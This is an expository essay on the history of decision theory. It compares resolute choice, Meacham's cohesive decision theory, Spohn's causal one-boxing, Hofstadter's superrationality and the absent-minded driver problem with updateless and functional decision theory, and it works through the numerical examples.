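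### Gauthier's doubts about past selves

Gauthier was sympathetic to resolute choice but came to doubt that his own theory could support it when a person's tastes change. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) traces his arguments with the example of a woman taking a coffee break. At the start, she prefers watching one episode of a television show to watching none, and none to two, because watching two would keep her from finishing her work. After one episode, she most wants to watch another. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and watches nothing, even though she prefers one episode to none throughout.

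In 1996, Gauthier argued that people should keep resolutions for the same reason they should keep assurances. If the woman had made no resolution, she would have watched nothing. Even when tempted, she thinks stopping after one episode is better than watching nothing, so by Gauthier's test she should stop.

A year later Gauthier was less sure. He wrote that part of the reason to cooperate with other people is that we regard them as ends in themselves, and that a person does not regard her earlier selves that way. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* objects that this abandons the project of "Assure and Threaten", in which Gauthier tried to justify keeping one's word purely by how well it serves one's own aims.

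In his 1997 paper, Gauthier also offered a new defense of resisting temptation. Even as the woman reaches for the second episode, she probably wants to stop after one tomorrow. Gauthier called such preferences about similar but distant choices "vanishing point" preferences, and thought the best way to deliberate was to act on them and ignore the passing ones. But the tempted woman would prefer a policy of acting on her distant preferences every time except this one. To rule that out, she has to want to treat similar cases alike, and pursuing her own aims doesn't require her to want that.

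McClennen's 1998 defense compares the results of resolute and sophisticated choice at each moment. The woman prefers one episode to none both before and after her tastes shift, so resolve makes her better off by her preferences at either time. He likened this to cooperation between her earlier and later selves. But if those selves are like separate people, the later one never agreed to anything. If they are the same person, she has changed her mind, and the farmer has no reason to help with the harvest once his neighbor no longer wants help. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* suggests that temptation may only obscure what the woman wants, without changing it. If she wants to finish her work all along, that is reason enough to stop after one episode, and she doesn't need a theory of resolute choice.

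McClennen's comparison also gives mixed results for the ticket holder, whose tastes never change. Suppose that instead of exchanging his ticket, the sophisticated chooser can pay $5 for a contract that commits him to the risky option. The resolute chooser gets the same gamble without the fee, so he is better off both before and after the draw. But if the sophisticated chooser exchanges his ticket, a resolute chooser with a lucky ticket can see that he would now have a certain $2,401 if he had done the same. Judging only by what can still happen, he would prefer that to his gamble. He can still call his plan the best only if he counts the 66 tickets he did not draw, just as a follower of UDT who pays Omega counts the side of the coin that did not come up.

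## Did any philosopher state the same rule independently?

Christopher Meacham built a decision rule around a person who follows a resolution he never actually made, a case McClennen mentioned only in a note. Meacham's rule is nearly the same as UDT's rule for ranking policies. Wolfgang Spohn found a way for a causal decision theorist to take one box in Newcomb's problem, by treating the agent's decision as a cause of the prediction.

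### Satan's Apple

Meacham was responding to *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003), which studies decision problems involving infinities. In one of its puzzles, Satan cuts an apple in half, then keeps halving what remains, forever. He offers Eve the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, and each later piece after half the previous wait, so he has offered her every piece within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden, which is worth −10 to her.

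Taking the first piece gains Eve 1/2 whatever she does about the others, because one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. Taking any other piece also gains her something, for the same reason. If she follows CDT or EDT and treats her choices as independent of one another, she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have ended up with 0 by refusing every piece, and almost 1 by taking only the first hundred. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares her to someone with circular preferences, because a series of choices that each look sensible can ruin either of them.

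Eve could avoid this if she could bind herself at the start to stop after a hundred pieces. Arntzenius and colleagues concluded that her reasoning is not at fault: "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind." Kydland and Prescott had drawn much the same lesson about governments.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, generalized this defense into what he called the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

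The principle would excuse EDT in several awkward cases. A follower of EDT takes both transparent boxes, but if he could bind himself before seeing them, he would bind himself to taking only box B. Arntzenius had also described a series of ten baseball games, each of which the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether he will win it. Whichever he hears, a follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox, because he would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. He expects to win once and lose nine times, for a total of −$7. Betting on the Yankees every time would bring him $7 on average, so he would bind himself to doing that if he could.

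Binding helps CDT less. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made her prediction before a CDT agent was born, he can't affect it by binding himself, so he still takes both boxes.

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle. He argues that giving Eve a way to bind herself changes her problem, and good advice in the new problem doesn't make up for bad advice in the original. Omniscience would help people too, but a theory must still give sensible advice to those who lack it. Meacham accepts that we shouldn't blame a theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But some theories can avoid Eve's disaster this way, and he constructs one.

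### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's cohesive decision theory prescribes "the acts that the agent would have bound herself to" if she had been able. It ranks comprehensive strategies. Such a strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of her current credences (degrees of belief), her current utilities, and the acts available to her. The value of a strategy CS is

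CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds w, ic stands for the agent's initial credences, and iu for her initial utilities. The colon is a placeholder. In the evidential version, the agent uses the probability of w given that she follows the strategy. In the causal version, she uses the probability that w would come about if she followed it. She finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present problem.

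What the agent has learned affects her current credences, and therefore which part of the strategy applies to her, but it doesn't affect which strategy is best. Dai's algorithm uses its input in much the same way.

In a note, Meacham explains that the theory doesn't require "willpower, plans or foresight", or any earlier commitment. This separates it from resolute choice on the usual reading and from Gauthier's 1994 theory. Meacham also asks what "initial credences" should mean. The credences a person happened to start life with seem an arbitrary choice, so Meacham prefers "ur-priors", the credences a person should have if she had no evidence.

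Several people had asked Meacham why anyone should act on initial rather than current credences. Meacham replied that they were assuming what was in dispute if they took a reasonable act to be one that maximizes expected utility by current credences. The case for the theory is that its verdicts seem right more often.

Some of the theory's verdicts are awkward, though. It allows Eve to stop eating but doesn't require it. She can always do slightly better by taking one more piece, so no strategy is best, and Meacham allows any that comes close enough to the upper limit. Each piece is part of some acceptable strategy, so Eve could take every piece, each under a different strategy, and still end up outside Eden. The theory also implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar for the atmosphere and not drink, even if she expects to drink once there, because it evaluates each strategy on the assumption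 that she will follow it.

A second version of the formula uses the agent's current utilities and her best estimate of her initial credences. The first version would hold Strotz's consumer to his original tastes, while the second would let him act on his new ones.

Meacham also sketches a "global" version that coordinates different people. A global strategy assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent, and each agent does her part in the best one. This could solve Dai's problem of the two numbered copies, since the best global strategy would have them choose differently. But the formula uses the utilities of whoever is choosing, so agents who want different things, who also gave Dai trouble, may select different global strategies.

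### Two tests of the rule

When the boxes are transparent, the evidential version selects the policy that is best ex ante, so the agent leaves the visible $1,000 behind, as he would under UDT and FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares present this verdict as a success. Meacham discusses an earlier transparent version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and lists the verdict among the theory's counterintuitive consequences.

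*Binding and Its Consequences* doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, but its formula applies directly. If the agent initially gives heads and tails equal credence, paying Omega is the better strategy, so he pays even though he made no commitment before the toss. His ur-priors must also give No-mega, who rewards people who wouldn't have paid, whatever probability is reasonable before he has any evidence. It is hard to say how small that probability should be.

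The causal version faces a further difficulty, which Greene describes. A strategy can cause a prediction only if the agent has it before the predictor examines him. Suppose the prediction takes place at noon on July 1, 2017. Judging by his ur-priors, the agent doesn't know whether he is choosing his strategy before or after that moment. Let q be his credence that he is choosing before it, and suppose the predictor is almost perfect. In the original Newcomb's problem, one-boxing gains him $999,000 if he is early enough and loses him $1,000 if he is too late, so it is the better strategy only if

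q × $999,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

which requires q to be above 0.001. Greene doubts that anyone could work out such a credence without evidence. The same reasoning applies to Omega. Paying costs $50 on average, and it gains $5,000 on average if the strategy can still affect Omega's prediction, so the causal version recommends paying only if the agent's credence that it can is above 1 percent.

Greene thinks the evidential version avoids this problem but fails in the smoking lesion case, where it would have people give up a harmless pleasure. He suggests that FDT might do better than either version, because its recommendations are based on what depends on the output of the agent's decision function, not on when the agent adopted a strategy.

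### Greene's "success-first" theories

Greene was one of the first academic philosophers to discuss these theories and FDT together. He groups Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham as proponents of "success-first" decision theories, which judge a way of making decisions by how well the people who use it tend to do. In Greene's account, they differ over the point from which an agent should evaluate his plans. Gauthier's early theory leaves this point unspecified. McClennen places it at the moment the agent actually made a resolution, so someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem after the prediction takes both boxes. Meacham requires only a hypothetical commitment, so the agent need not have known about the problem beforehand. Greene writes in a note that the motivations for FDT "seem to align perfectly" with those for cohesive decision theory.

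Dai has since come to a similar view of the rule itself. He thinks cohesive decision theory is equivalent to updateless EDT or updateless CDT, depending on the version, but lacks UDT's view of the agent as an algorithm. This matters when the predictor acted before the agent was born. The causal version then recommends taking both boxes if the agent knows from the start that his strategy comes too late to affect the prediction. The evidential version recommends one-boxing if his initial credences link his strategy to the prediction, but it doesn't explain why they should. UDT's explanation is that the predictor was working out the result of the same computation as the agent.

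### Spohn's decision as a common cause

Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but he came to find it self-pitying for causal decision theorists to complain that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that they can take one box and get rich without giving up their theory.

The usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem has a node for the agent's act and another for the prediction. Both affect how much money he gets, but no arrow connects them, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. Spohn adds a node for the decision, meaning the beliefs, desires and intention that lead to the act. If the agent has made up his mind before the prediction, and the predictor responds to his state of mind, his decision causes both the prediction and the act, without any backward causation. Even CDT then recommends deciding to one-box.

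Spohn then shows how to remove the extra node, the decision that causes both the act and the prediction, and recover an ordinary decision problem. The act and the prediction are still correlated without it, so he connects them with an arrow. Causal theorists delete all arrows that point to the act, because someone deliberating about an act treats it as up to him. They would therefore delete an arrow from the prediction to the act, and lose the information that the two had a common cause. So Spohn draws the arrow from the act to the prediction. This arrow only records the effect of the removed decision, though it looks like backward causation.

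Ellery Eells had used a similar graph to defend two-boxing, in which some unknown earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision. Once the agent knows what he has decided, his act gives him no further evidence about the prediction, so he may as well take both boxes. Spohn illustrates the difference with a version of the smoking lesion. He agrees that people should smoke in that case, but if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person wouldn't want to smoke and so wouldn't do it. The dispute is about whether the predictor responds to the decision itself or to something that came before it.

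Spohn's graph fits Kavka's toxin puzzle well, because the man has to form his intention before midnight. It fits Newcomb's problem less well, because the agent usually hears about the boxes only after the prediction. Spohn answers that the agent may have been "committed to one-box all along", and that deliberating only reveals this to him. People similarly believe that no polar bears live wild in Africa, even if they have never thought about it. Spohn admitted that this might be the weak part of his account. Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, replied to Spohn with an analysis based on "causal knowledge patterns", a different way of representing what the agent knows.

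Spohn's rule is not updateless, because the agent calculates with the probabilities he has when he decides rather than with a prior. If he decides only after seeing that transparent box B is full, his decision comes too late to influence the prediction, and he takes both boxes. If he decided before the predictor examined him, he takes only B, because Spohn counts someone as decided only if he refuses to reconsider. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who first decides after the coin lands tails gives heads no weight and refuses to pay. Spohn could recommend paying only by supposing that the agent had committed to it before the toss. Spohn also left open what rule should govern a series of decisions, though he sketched one that combines sophisticated and resolute choice.

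Spohn's decision node resembles the one in Yudkowsky's TDT, since both affect the act and the prediction. But Spohn's node is a state of mind at a particular time, not the result of a computation, so it can't influence a prediction made before the agent was born. Judging by his 2012 paper, Soares and Fallenstein were therefore generous in crediting Spohn with viewing the agent as an algorithm. Kollin suggests that combining Spohn's version of CDT with Meacham's way of ranking strategies would give something close to a causal form of UDT. Neither Spohn nor Meacham proposed this combination.

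### What the dates show

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2003 | Spohn presents a first version of his argument |
| 2006 | Dai posts an early form of UDT to a mailing list |
| 2008 | *Philosophical Studies* receives Meacham's article |
| May 20, 2009 | Meacham dates a draft that contains the rule |
| May 30–31, 2009 | Meacham and Spohn give talks at a conference in Ann Arbor |
| August 2009 | Dai posts UDT 1.0 on LessWrong |
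| February 2010 | Dai posts UDT 1.1 |
| 2010 | Meacham's article appears |
| 2012 | Spohn's article appears |

Meacham's 2009 draft of *Binding and Its Consequences* calls the rule "committal decision theory" but gives the same formula as the published article. The draft predates Dai's August post by almost three months, so Meacham can't have taken the rule from that post. The draft also ranks whole strategies, which Dai began to do only with UDT 1.1, about nine months after the draft. The journal's date of receipt is weaker evidence, because the 2008 manuscript may not have contained the rule.

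Dai has pointed out that both philosophers published their papers after he had written about UDT. That is true of the journal articles, but both had presented their ideas in public before he wrote about it. The program of the University of Michigan's *Second Formal Epistemology Festival* (2009) lists Meacham's talk on May 30 and Spohn's on May 31. But Dai's 2006 message is older than Meacham's draft, so Dai had at least an early form of his theory before either talk.

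Meacham also had predecessors, and cites Gauthier, McClennen and the philosopher Michael Bratman as having proposed similar rules. None of the works Meacham lists comes from LessWrong, but people can pick up an idea without knowing or recording its source. The two groups had at least one indirect link through Kenny Easwaran. He spoke at the same festival as Meacham and Spohn, and a reader quoted his account of the beggar and the god under Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. The dates rule out some ways that one theory could have been copied from another, but not unrecorded conversations.

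## What did Hofstadter's superrationality anticipate?

Douglas Hofstadter came close to treating the agent as a computation that other people might also be running, which neither Meacham nor Spohn did. In two 1983 columns for *Scientific American*, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he argued that if reason dictates an answer to a problem, it dictates the same answer to everyone who faces that problem. A rational player should therefore give the answer that is best for him if everyone gives it. Hofstadter called this superrationality.

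### A letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to telephone him with a letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, without consulting anyone. Each answer would count as that person's move in a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one of the pair cooperated, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing.

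Each player would earn 19 × $3 = $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. But if k of the other nineteen cooperate, a player earns 3k dollars by cooperating and 5k + (19 − k) by defecting, so defecting always earns 19 + k dollars more. Sidney Nagel, one of the twenty, lost sleep looking for a way to justify cooperating, then decided that he might as well treat the other answers as fixed. Robert Axelrod, whose work had shown how well cooperative strategies do when the game repeats, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round.

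Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43, and each cooperator earned 5 × $3 = $15. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned 19 × $3 = $57, which is $14 more than the defectors got.

Hofstadter had expected most of the players to cooperate, and to follow the same reasoning he did. He compares them to a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who each divide 507 by 13. Neither influences the other, but both get 39 if they calculate correctly. If the players rely on reasoning alone, they will all reach the same choice, so each only has to compare the $57 they get if all cooperate with the $19 they get if all defect.

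Even the cooperators mostly had motives other than superrationality. One tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be swindled into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than swindle someone by selling it, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. The result is good evidence that bright people don't reason superrationally unprompted, but it doesn't show how a group would do if its members reasoned that way and knew that the others did too. The argument requires such a group, in which each player relies on the others to be rational, relies on them to rely on this too, and so on.

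Such confidence is fragile, as a game invented by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf shows. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is best if the others hold back, so even a conventional game theorist could recommend it. But if each of the other nineteen has more than about an 11 percent chance of pushing, pushing has the higher expected payoff. A player who has a slight doubt will suspect that the others have it too, which gives him more reason to doubt. Hofstadter thought clever players might talk themselves into pushing sooner than slow ones would.

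### Letting a die decide

Hofstadter also invented the Platonia dilemma, in which a trillionaire offers $1 billion to any of twenty leading thinkers who sends a telegram, provided that no one else does. The players can't communicate, and a winner can't share the money.

If they all reason alike, they all lose by sending a telegram, and they all lose by not sending one. Hofstadter's solution is for each to send a telegram with probability p. With N players, the chance that exactly one does so is

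N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1)

The chance that someone wins is largest when each of the N players enters with probability 1/N. If twenty players each roll a twenty-sided die and enter only on one chosen number, there is about a 38 percent chance that someone wins. Each player's chance is just under 2 percent, so with a $1 billion prize each expects about $19 million. Randomizing doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma with Hofstadter's payoffs. If two players both cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is largest when p is 1.

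Many people objected that a player whose die comes up wrong has nothing to lose by sending a telegram anyway. Hofstadter replied that someone who would do this never really decided to abide by the die. For players who doubt their willpower, he imagined a button that rolls the die and acts on the result, but he thought a superrational player would not need it.

Hofstadter was recommending something like resolute choice. If the others follow their dice, a player who cheats after a bad roll has a 38 percent chance of winning. If they all reason as he does, they all cheat and he gets nothing, but he would also get nothing by holding back. Shared reasoning therefore removes his reason to cheat without giving him a reason to hold back. The plan looks better only when judged before the roll, when it gives him almost a 2 percent chance of a billion dollars.

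Hofstadter ended his June column with a real contest, the Luring Lottery. Anyone could enter as many times as they liked by writing a number on a postcard, and the prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Hofstadter later guessed that about 10,000 readers had thought about it seriously. If so, each should have rolled the equivalent of a 6,667-sided die and sent in one entry only if a chosen face came up. This plan would have had about a 22 percent chance of producing no entries, but an average payout of nearly $520,000.

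Hofstadter received more than 2,000 replies. 1,133 asked for a single entry, and those alone would have cut the prize to less than $900. Another 33 asked for a million entries, and 14 asked for a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Some used mathematical logic to define numbers so large that he couldn't tell which was the largest, and the prize was effectively zero.

We can't tell from the postcards how many readers reasoned superrationally, because nearly all who did would have rolled the wrong number and sent no entry. A few wrote to say they had done this. But one person with a googolplex of entries was enough to destroy the prize, however many others held back.

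### Rapoport, Davis and Lewis

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces Hofstadter's argument to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who proposed it in 1966 but did not press it strongly and later supported a different solution. The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended a version of the argument in 1977 and 1985. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), he tried to show that rationality requires cooperation under certain conditions.

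David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) connected the argument to predictors. In Lewis's version, each prisoner can take $1,000 from a transparent box, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if his partner leaves the $1,000 in his own box. Neither prisoner can affect what his partner does. The only difference from Newcomb's problem is that the partner's choice replaces the prediction.

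Lewis argues that this difference doesn't matter. The million could depend on any process that might be used to predict the agent's choice, whether or not anyone thinks of it as a prediction. The most obvious method is to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and see what it does. The replica could be a perfect duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or just another person, such as the other prisoner.

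Under EDT, leaving the thousand can be better even if the other prisoner is a poor replica of the agent. Let A be the agent's probability that the other prisoner makes the same choice if the agent takes the thousand, and B the agent's probability of the same choice if the agent leaves it. Leaving it is worth B × $1,000,000 and taking it is worth $1,000 + (1 − A) × $1,000,000, so under EDT leaving it is better whenever the average of A and B is above 0.5005.

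With Hofstadter's payoffs, two players must be more likely to match for cooperating to be the better choice. If they match with probability m whichever move they choose, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m), so m must be above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, gets the same figure for a typical set of prison sentences. Two of Hofstadter's friends picked at random would have given the same answer only 56 percent of the time.

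Lewis showed that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem, and he recommended taking the thousand in both. He would do so however alike the partners were, even if they were certain to make the same choice.

### Evidence or effect?

Lewis's reason is the usual objection to superrationality. If someone else reasons as I do, that is evidence about what he will choose, but my choice has no effect on his. Collins adds that an agreement in thought would not be stable, because if both prisoners had settled on silence, each could see that he would do better to confess.

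Hofstadter imagines that the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on the table. He compares the player to a schoolgirl who is about to hand in 49 as the answer to a division problem, checks it, and changes it to 39. She now thinks the other children's envelopes contained 39 all along, not that their answers changed when hers did. Likewise, a player who finds a convincing argument for defecting should conclude that the others have found it too, so he can't expect to be the only one who switches.

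Others have defended the same connection without claiming it is causal. Leslie (1991) imagines a double in the other half of the universe who is sure to throw a stone if he does. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it just as good as causing for making sure things get done.

In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno treats the dispute as one about beliefs. If a player believes that his opponent will match his choice, cooperating is best given that belief, and the belief is logically coherent. Critics exclude it by adding an independence condition, which requires a player to consider the same choices by his opponent possible whatever he supposes himself to do. Anyone who accepts the condition will defect, but accepting it already settles most of what Lewis and Hofstadter disagree about.

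Hofstadter's reply shows that a superrational player can't exploit others like him, but not yet that he should cooperate. A causal decision theorist can agree that all rational players give the same answer and say that the answer is D. For such a theorist, reason leading everyone to C is as impossible as 507 divided by 13 being 49.

Hofstadter has to ask this kind of question, because he finds the rational answer by comparing a world where reason leads to C with one where it leads to D. At most one is possible, so the other is a logical counterfactual, the same difficulty that Yudkowsky later acknowledged in TDT. The comparison with arithmetic is also limited, because the superrational player settles on C by asking which answer would have better results, and the schoolgirl doesn't decide between 39 and 49 that way. Hofstadter called his solution "a benign circle of logic", but he had no theory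 of how to reason about the answer that turns out to be impossible.

### Rules for everyone alike

The economist John Harsanyi had already reached a similar rule through ethics. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), he defended rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rule that would do the most good if everyone followed it. Voting was one of his examples. Suppose 1,000 people support an important measure, 800 opponents are certain to vote, and voting is a minor nuisance. A supporter who considers only the effects of his own vote will stay home unless he thinks it will be decisive, and if enough supporters do so, the measure fails. If they all follow a rule of voting, it passes. As in the Platonia dilemma, randomizing works even better. If each supporter votes with probability 0.85, the measure will almost certainly pass and about 150 people can stay home.

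Harsanyi's rule is meant to benefit everyone, while Hofstadter asked his friends to make as much money for themselves as they could. The two aims lead to the same answer in the mailed dilemma, because players who all make the same choice earn the same amount.

John Roemer, another economist, developed a related idea in *How We Cooperate* (2019). His "Kantian" optimizers ask which action they would like everyone to take, instead of taking the others' actions as given. When people's positions differ, Roemer asks about proportional changes. For example, people who fish in the same lake for different numbers of hours are in one kind of Kantian equilibrium if none of them would want everyone's hours to rise or fall by the same percentage. This covers some unequal positions that Hofstadter's rule does not. But Roemer's optimizers don't think their own choices determine what others do. They reason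 in the Kantian way out of fairness or solidarity, and because they trust others to do the same.

### What FDT adds

Yudkowsky and Soares open with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, and their argument for cooperating is very close to Hofstadter's. They too compare the players to separate calculations of the same sum. In the LessWrong post *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, gwern (2012) suggests that Hofstadter's columns may have been Yudkowsky's main inspiration. But Demski notes in a wiki entry that Hofstadter never published a full theory. He worked from examples, mainly symmetric games.

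FDT does not need the symmetry that Hofstadter's rule relies on. Parfit's driver has different aims from the hitchhiker and faces a different choice, so Hofstadter's rule does not apply to the hitchhiker, while under FDT he should pay. Hofstadter's rule also falls short for Dai's two numbered copies, because it gives everyone the same answer and they have to choose differently. By tossing coins they can average at most $5 each, half of what they get under UDT 1.1.

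Hofstadter also had no rule for a mixed group, in which only some players reason alike. A LessWrong reader called orthonormal, commenting on gwern's post, proposed that a player should regard himself as choosing for everyone who thinks as he does. Suppose that b of the other nineteen players will do whatever he does, and that k of the rest will cooperate regardless. He earns 3b + 3k dollars by cooperating and 19 + 4k by defecting. Cooperating therefore earns him more only if b is at least seven when k is zero, or at least nine when k is six. Orthonormal concluded that defecting was correct in 1983, since none of Hofstadter's friends had reasoned this way. Caspar Oesterheld disagreed, arguing that someone who has just thought of the argument has only his own case as evidence, so he should treat his decision as strong evidence of what the others will do.

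Players can also resemble each other in ways that don't depend on their reasoning. Hofstadter observes that two distant counties may vote alike because similar pressures act on their voters, and he tells people deciding whether to save heating fuel in a shortage to think of themselves as typical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that real twins are more likely than strangers to cooperate, but apparently no one suggests that they do so because of the symmetry argument. Under EDT, any such correlation counts in favor of cooperating, but under FDT, a shared temperament is irrelevant if it doesn't work through the agent's decision function.

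In the Platonia dilemma, Hofstadter's players observe only the roll of a die before they act. His advice to abide by the roll is a small case of policy selection, but he did not extend the idea to other kinds of information. In counterfactual mugging, no other player faces the same problem and the agent has already seen the coin land tails, so Hofstadter's rule doesn't settle whether the agent should pay.

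## What did the absent-minded driver debate establish?

The absent-minded driver can't tell two highway exits apart, so he chooses the same way at both. His problem is similar to that of Hofstadter's players, who choose alike because they reason alike, but it involves only one person. As Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out, his poor memory is enough to link the two decisions, without any predictor.

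Two economists introduced the absent-minded driver in *Games and Economic Behavior*, and other game theorists replied in the same volume. They disagreed about whether a rational driver would want to abandon his best plan, and about what he should believe when he reaches an exit.

### The best plan

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) describes a man sitting in a bar, planning his drive home. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed another, and he has no way to leave himself a reminder.

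If he plans to exit, he always takes the first exit and gets 0. If he plans to drive on, he gets 1. He can do better by randomizing. Suppose he drives on with probability p at each exit. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of V is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to drive on with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

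Randomizing helps here, as in Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, because a single rule governs more than one choice. John Isbell proved in 1957 that randomizing can beat every fixed plan only if the agent might pass through the same information set twice. It also helps only because the driver forgets. McGregor, timorl and Virgo prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) that, in a broad class of environments, a policy involving chance is never the single best of all possible policies. They use a problem based on the driver's to show that such a policy can still be the single best one for an agent without memory.

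### Why the driver wants to change his plan

Suppose first that he can't randomize, so he plans to drive on. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while driving on is worth 1, so he wants to exit. But if he concludes that he would have exited at the first exit too, he must be at the first exit, and he should drive on.

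Piccione and Rubinstein stress that this change of mind is unusual. The driver's tastes are the same as they were in the bar, and he has learned nothing, because he always knew he would reach an exit.

Randomizing doesn't remove the conflict. If he made the trip many times with p = 2/3, he would reach the first exit every time and the second on two trips out of three. Three-fifths of his arrivals would then be at the first exit, so he gives that possibility a probability of 3/5. Call this probability α. If he now picks a new p for this exit and any later one, he expects

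α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

where 4 − 3p is what he can expect starting from the second exit. The total is largest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α). With α = 3/5, that is 1/3, which promises him 1.8 instead of the 1.6 he expects from his original plan. Yet if he gave in to this reasoning at the first exit of every trip, he would in effect have been following p = 1/3 from the start, and V(1/3) is only 1.

The only plan he wouldn't want to change in this way is to drive on with probability 4/9. Under that plan, he thinks he is at the first exit with probability 9/13, and the formula returns 4/9 again. But when he evaluates this plan at the bar, it is worth only about 1.19.

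### Choosing only at this exit

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is a paradox. They argue that at an exit he can decide only what to do there, and must take what he does at the other exit as given. But he knows that he will reason the same way at both exits, so a satisfactory answer must be best at this exit, assuming he follows it at the other.

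Suppose he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he exits now, he expects 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he drives on and this is the first exit, he reaches the second, where he expects 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If this is the second exit, he gets 1. Driving on is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. He is indifferent between exiting and driving on, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Game theorists would call the plan an equilibrium among the driver's successive selves.

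For any other probability q of driving on at the other exit, α is 1/(1 + q), and driving on now is better than exiting by

(4 − 6q)/(1 + q)

This is zero only when q is 2/3. The numerator is the slope of V, for a reason that applies well beyond this example. A slight change to a plan alters what the agent does everywhere the plan applies, so its total effect ex ante is the sum of its effects at each place, weighted by how often he gets there. The driver's beliefs use the same weights, scaled to add up to one. So if no slight change to the plan would help ex ante, he can't expect to gain by changing his act at the exit where he finds himself.

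Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved this in general. They said that this part of their paper owed much to discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. They called the approach "modified multiself" because each self takes the others' behavior as fixed. They disagreed with Aumann and colleagues about whether a rational driver must reason this way.

### The reply, and two other proposals

Aumann and colleagues dismissed the driver's control over the other exit as a "mysterious psychic process". In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) called it plausible but not compelling to assume that the driver controls only his present act. They asked what psychic process would convince him that changing his mind here tells him nothing about what he will do in identical circumstances later. The disagreement is much like the one over the twin prisoner's dilemma, with the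 driver's other self as the twin.

They also thought the paradox was strongest when the driver couldn't randomize. If he would drive on at the other exit, he does better by exiting here. If he would exit at the other exit, he must be at the first one now, so he does better by driving on. Neither fixed plan passes Aumann and colleagues' test, although driving on is clearly the better of the two. Local reasoning is guaranteed to support the best plan only if the agent can randomize.

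Piccione and Rubinstein also imagined a computer program that gives the driver the rational probability of driving on. At each exit he can type Y to accept its answer, or N to replace the program with one that uses another fixed probability from then on. A driver who trusts the program should presumably always type Y, but if it gives 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3, he expects a payoff of 1.8 from typing N and 1.6 from typing Y.

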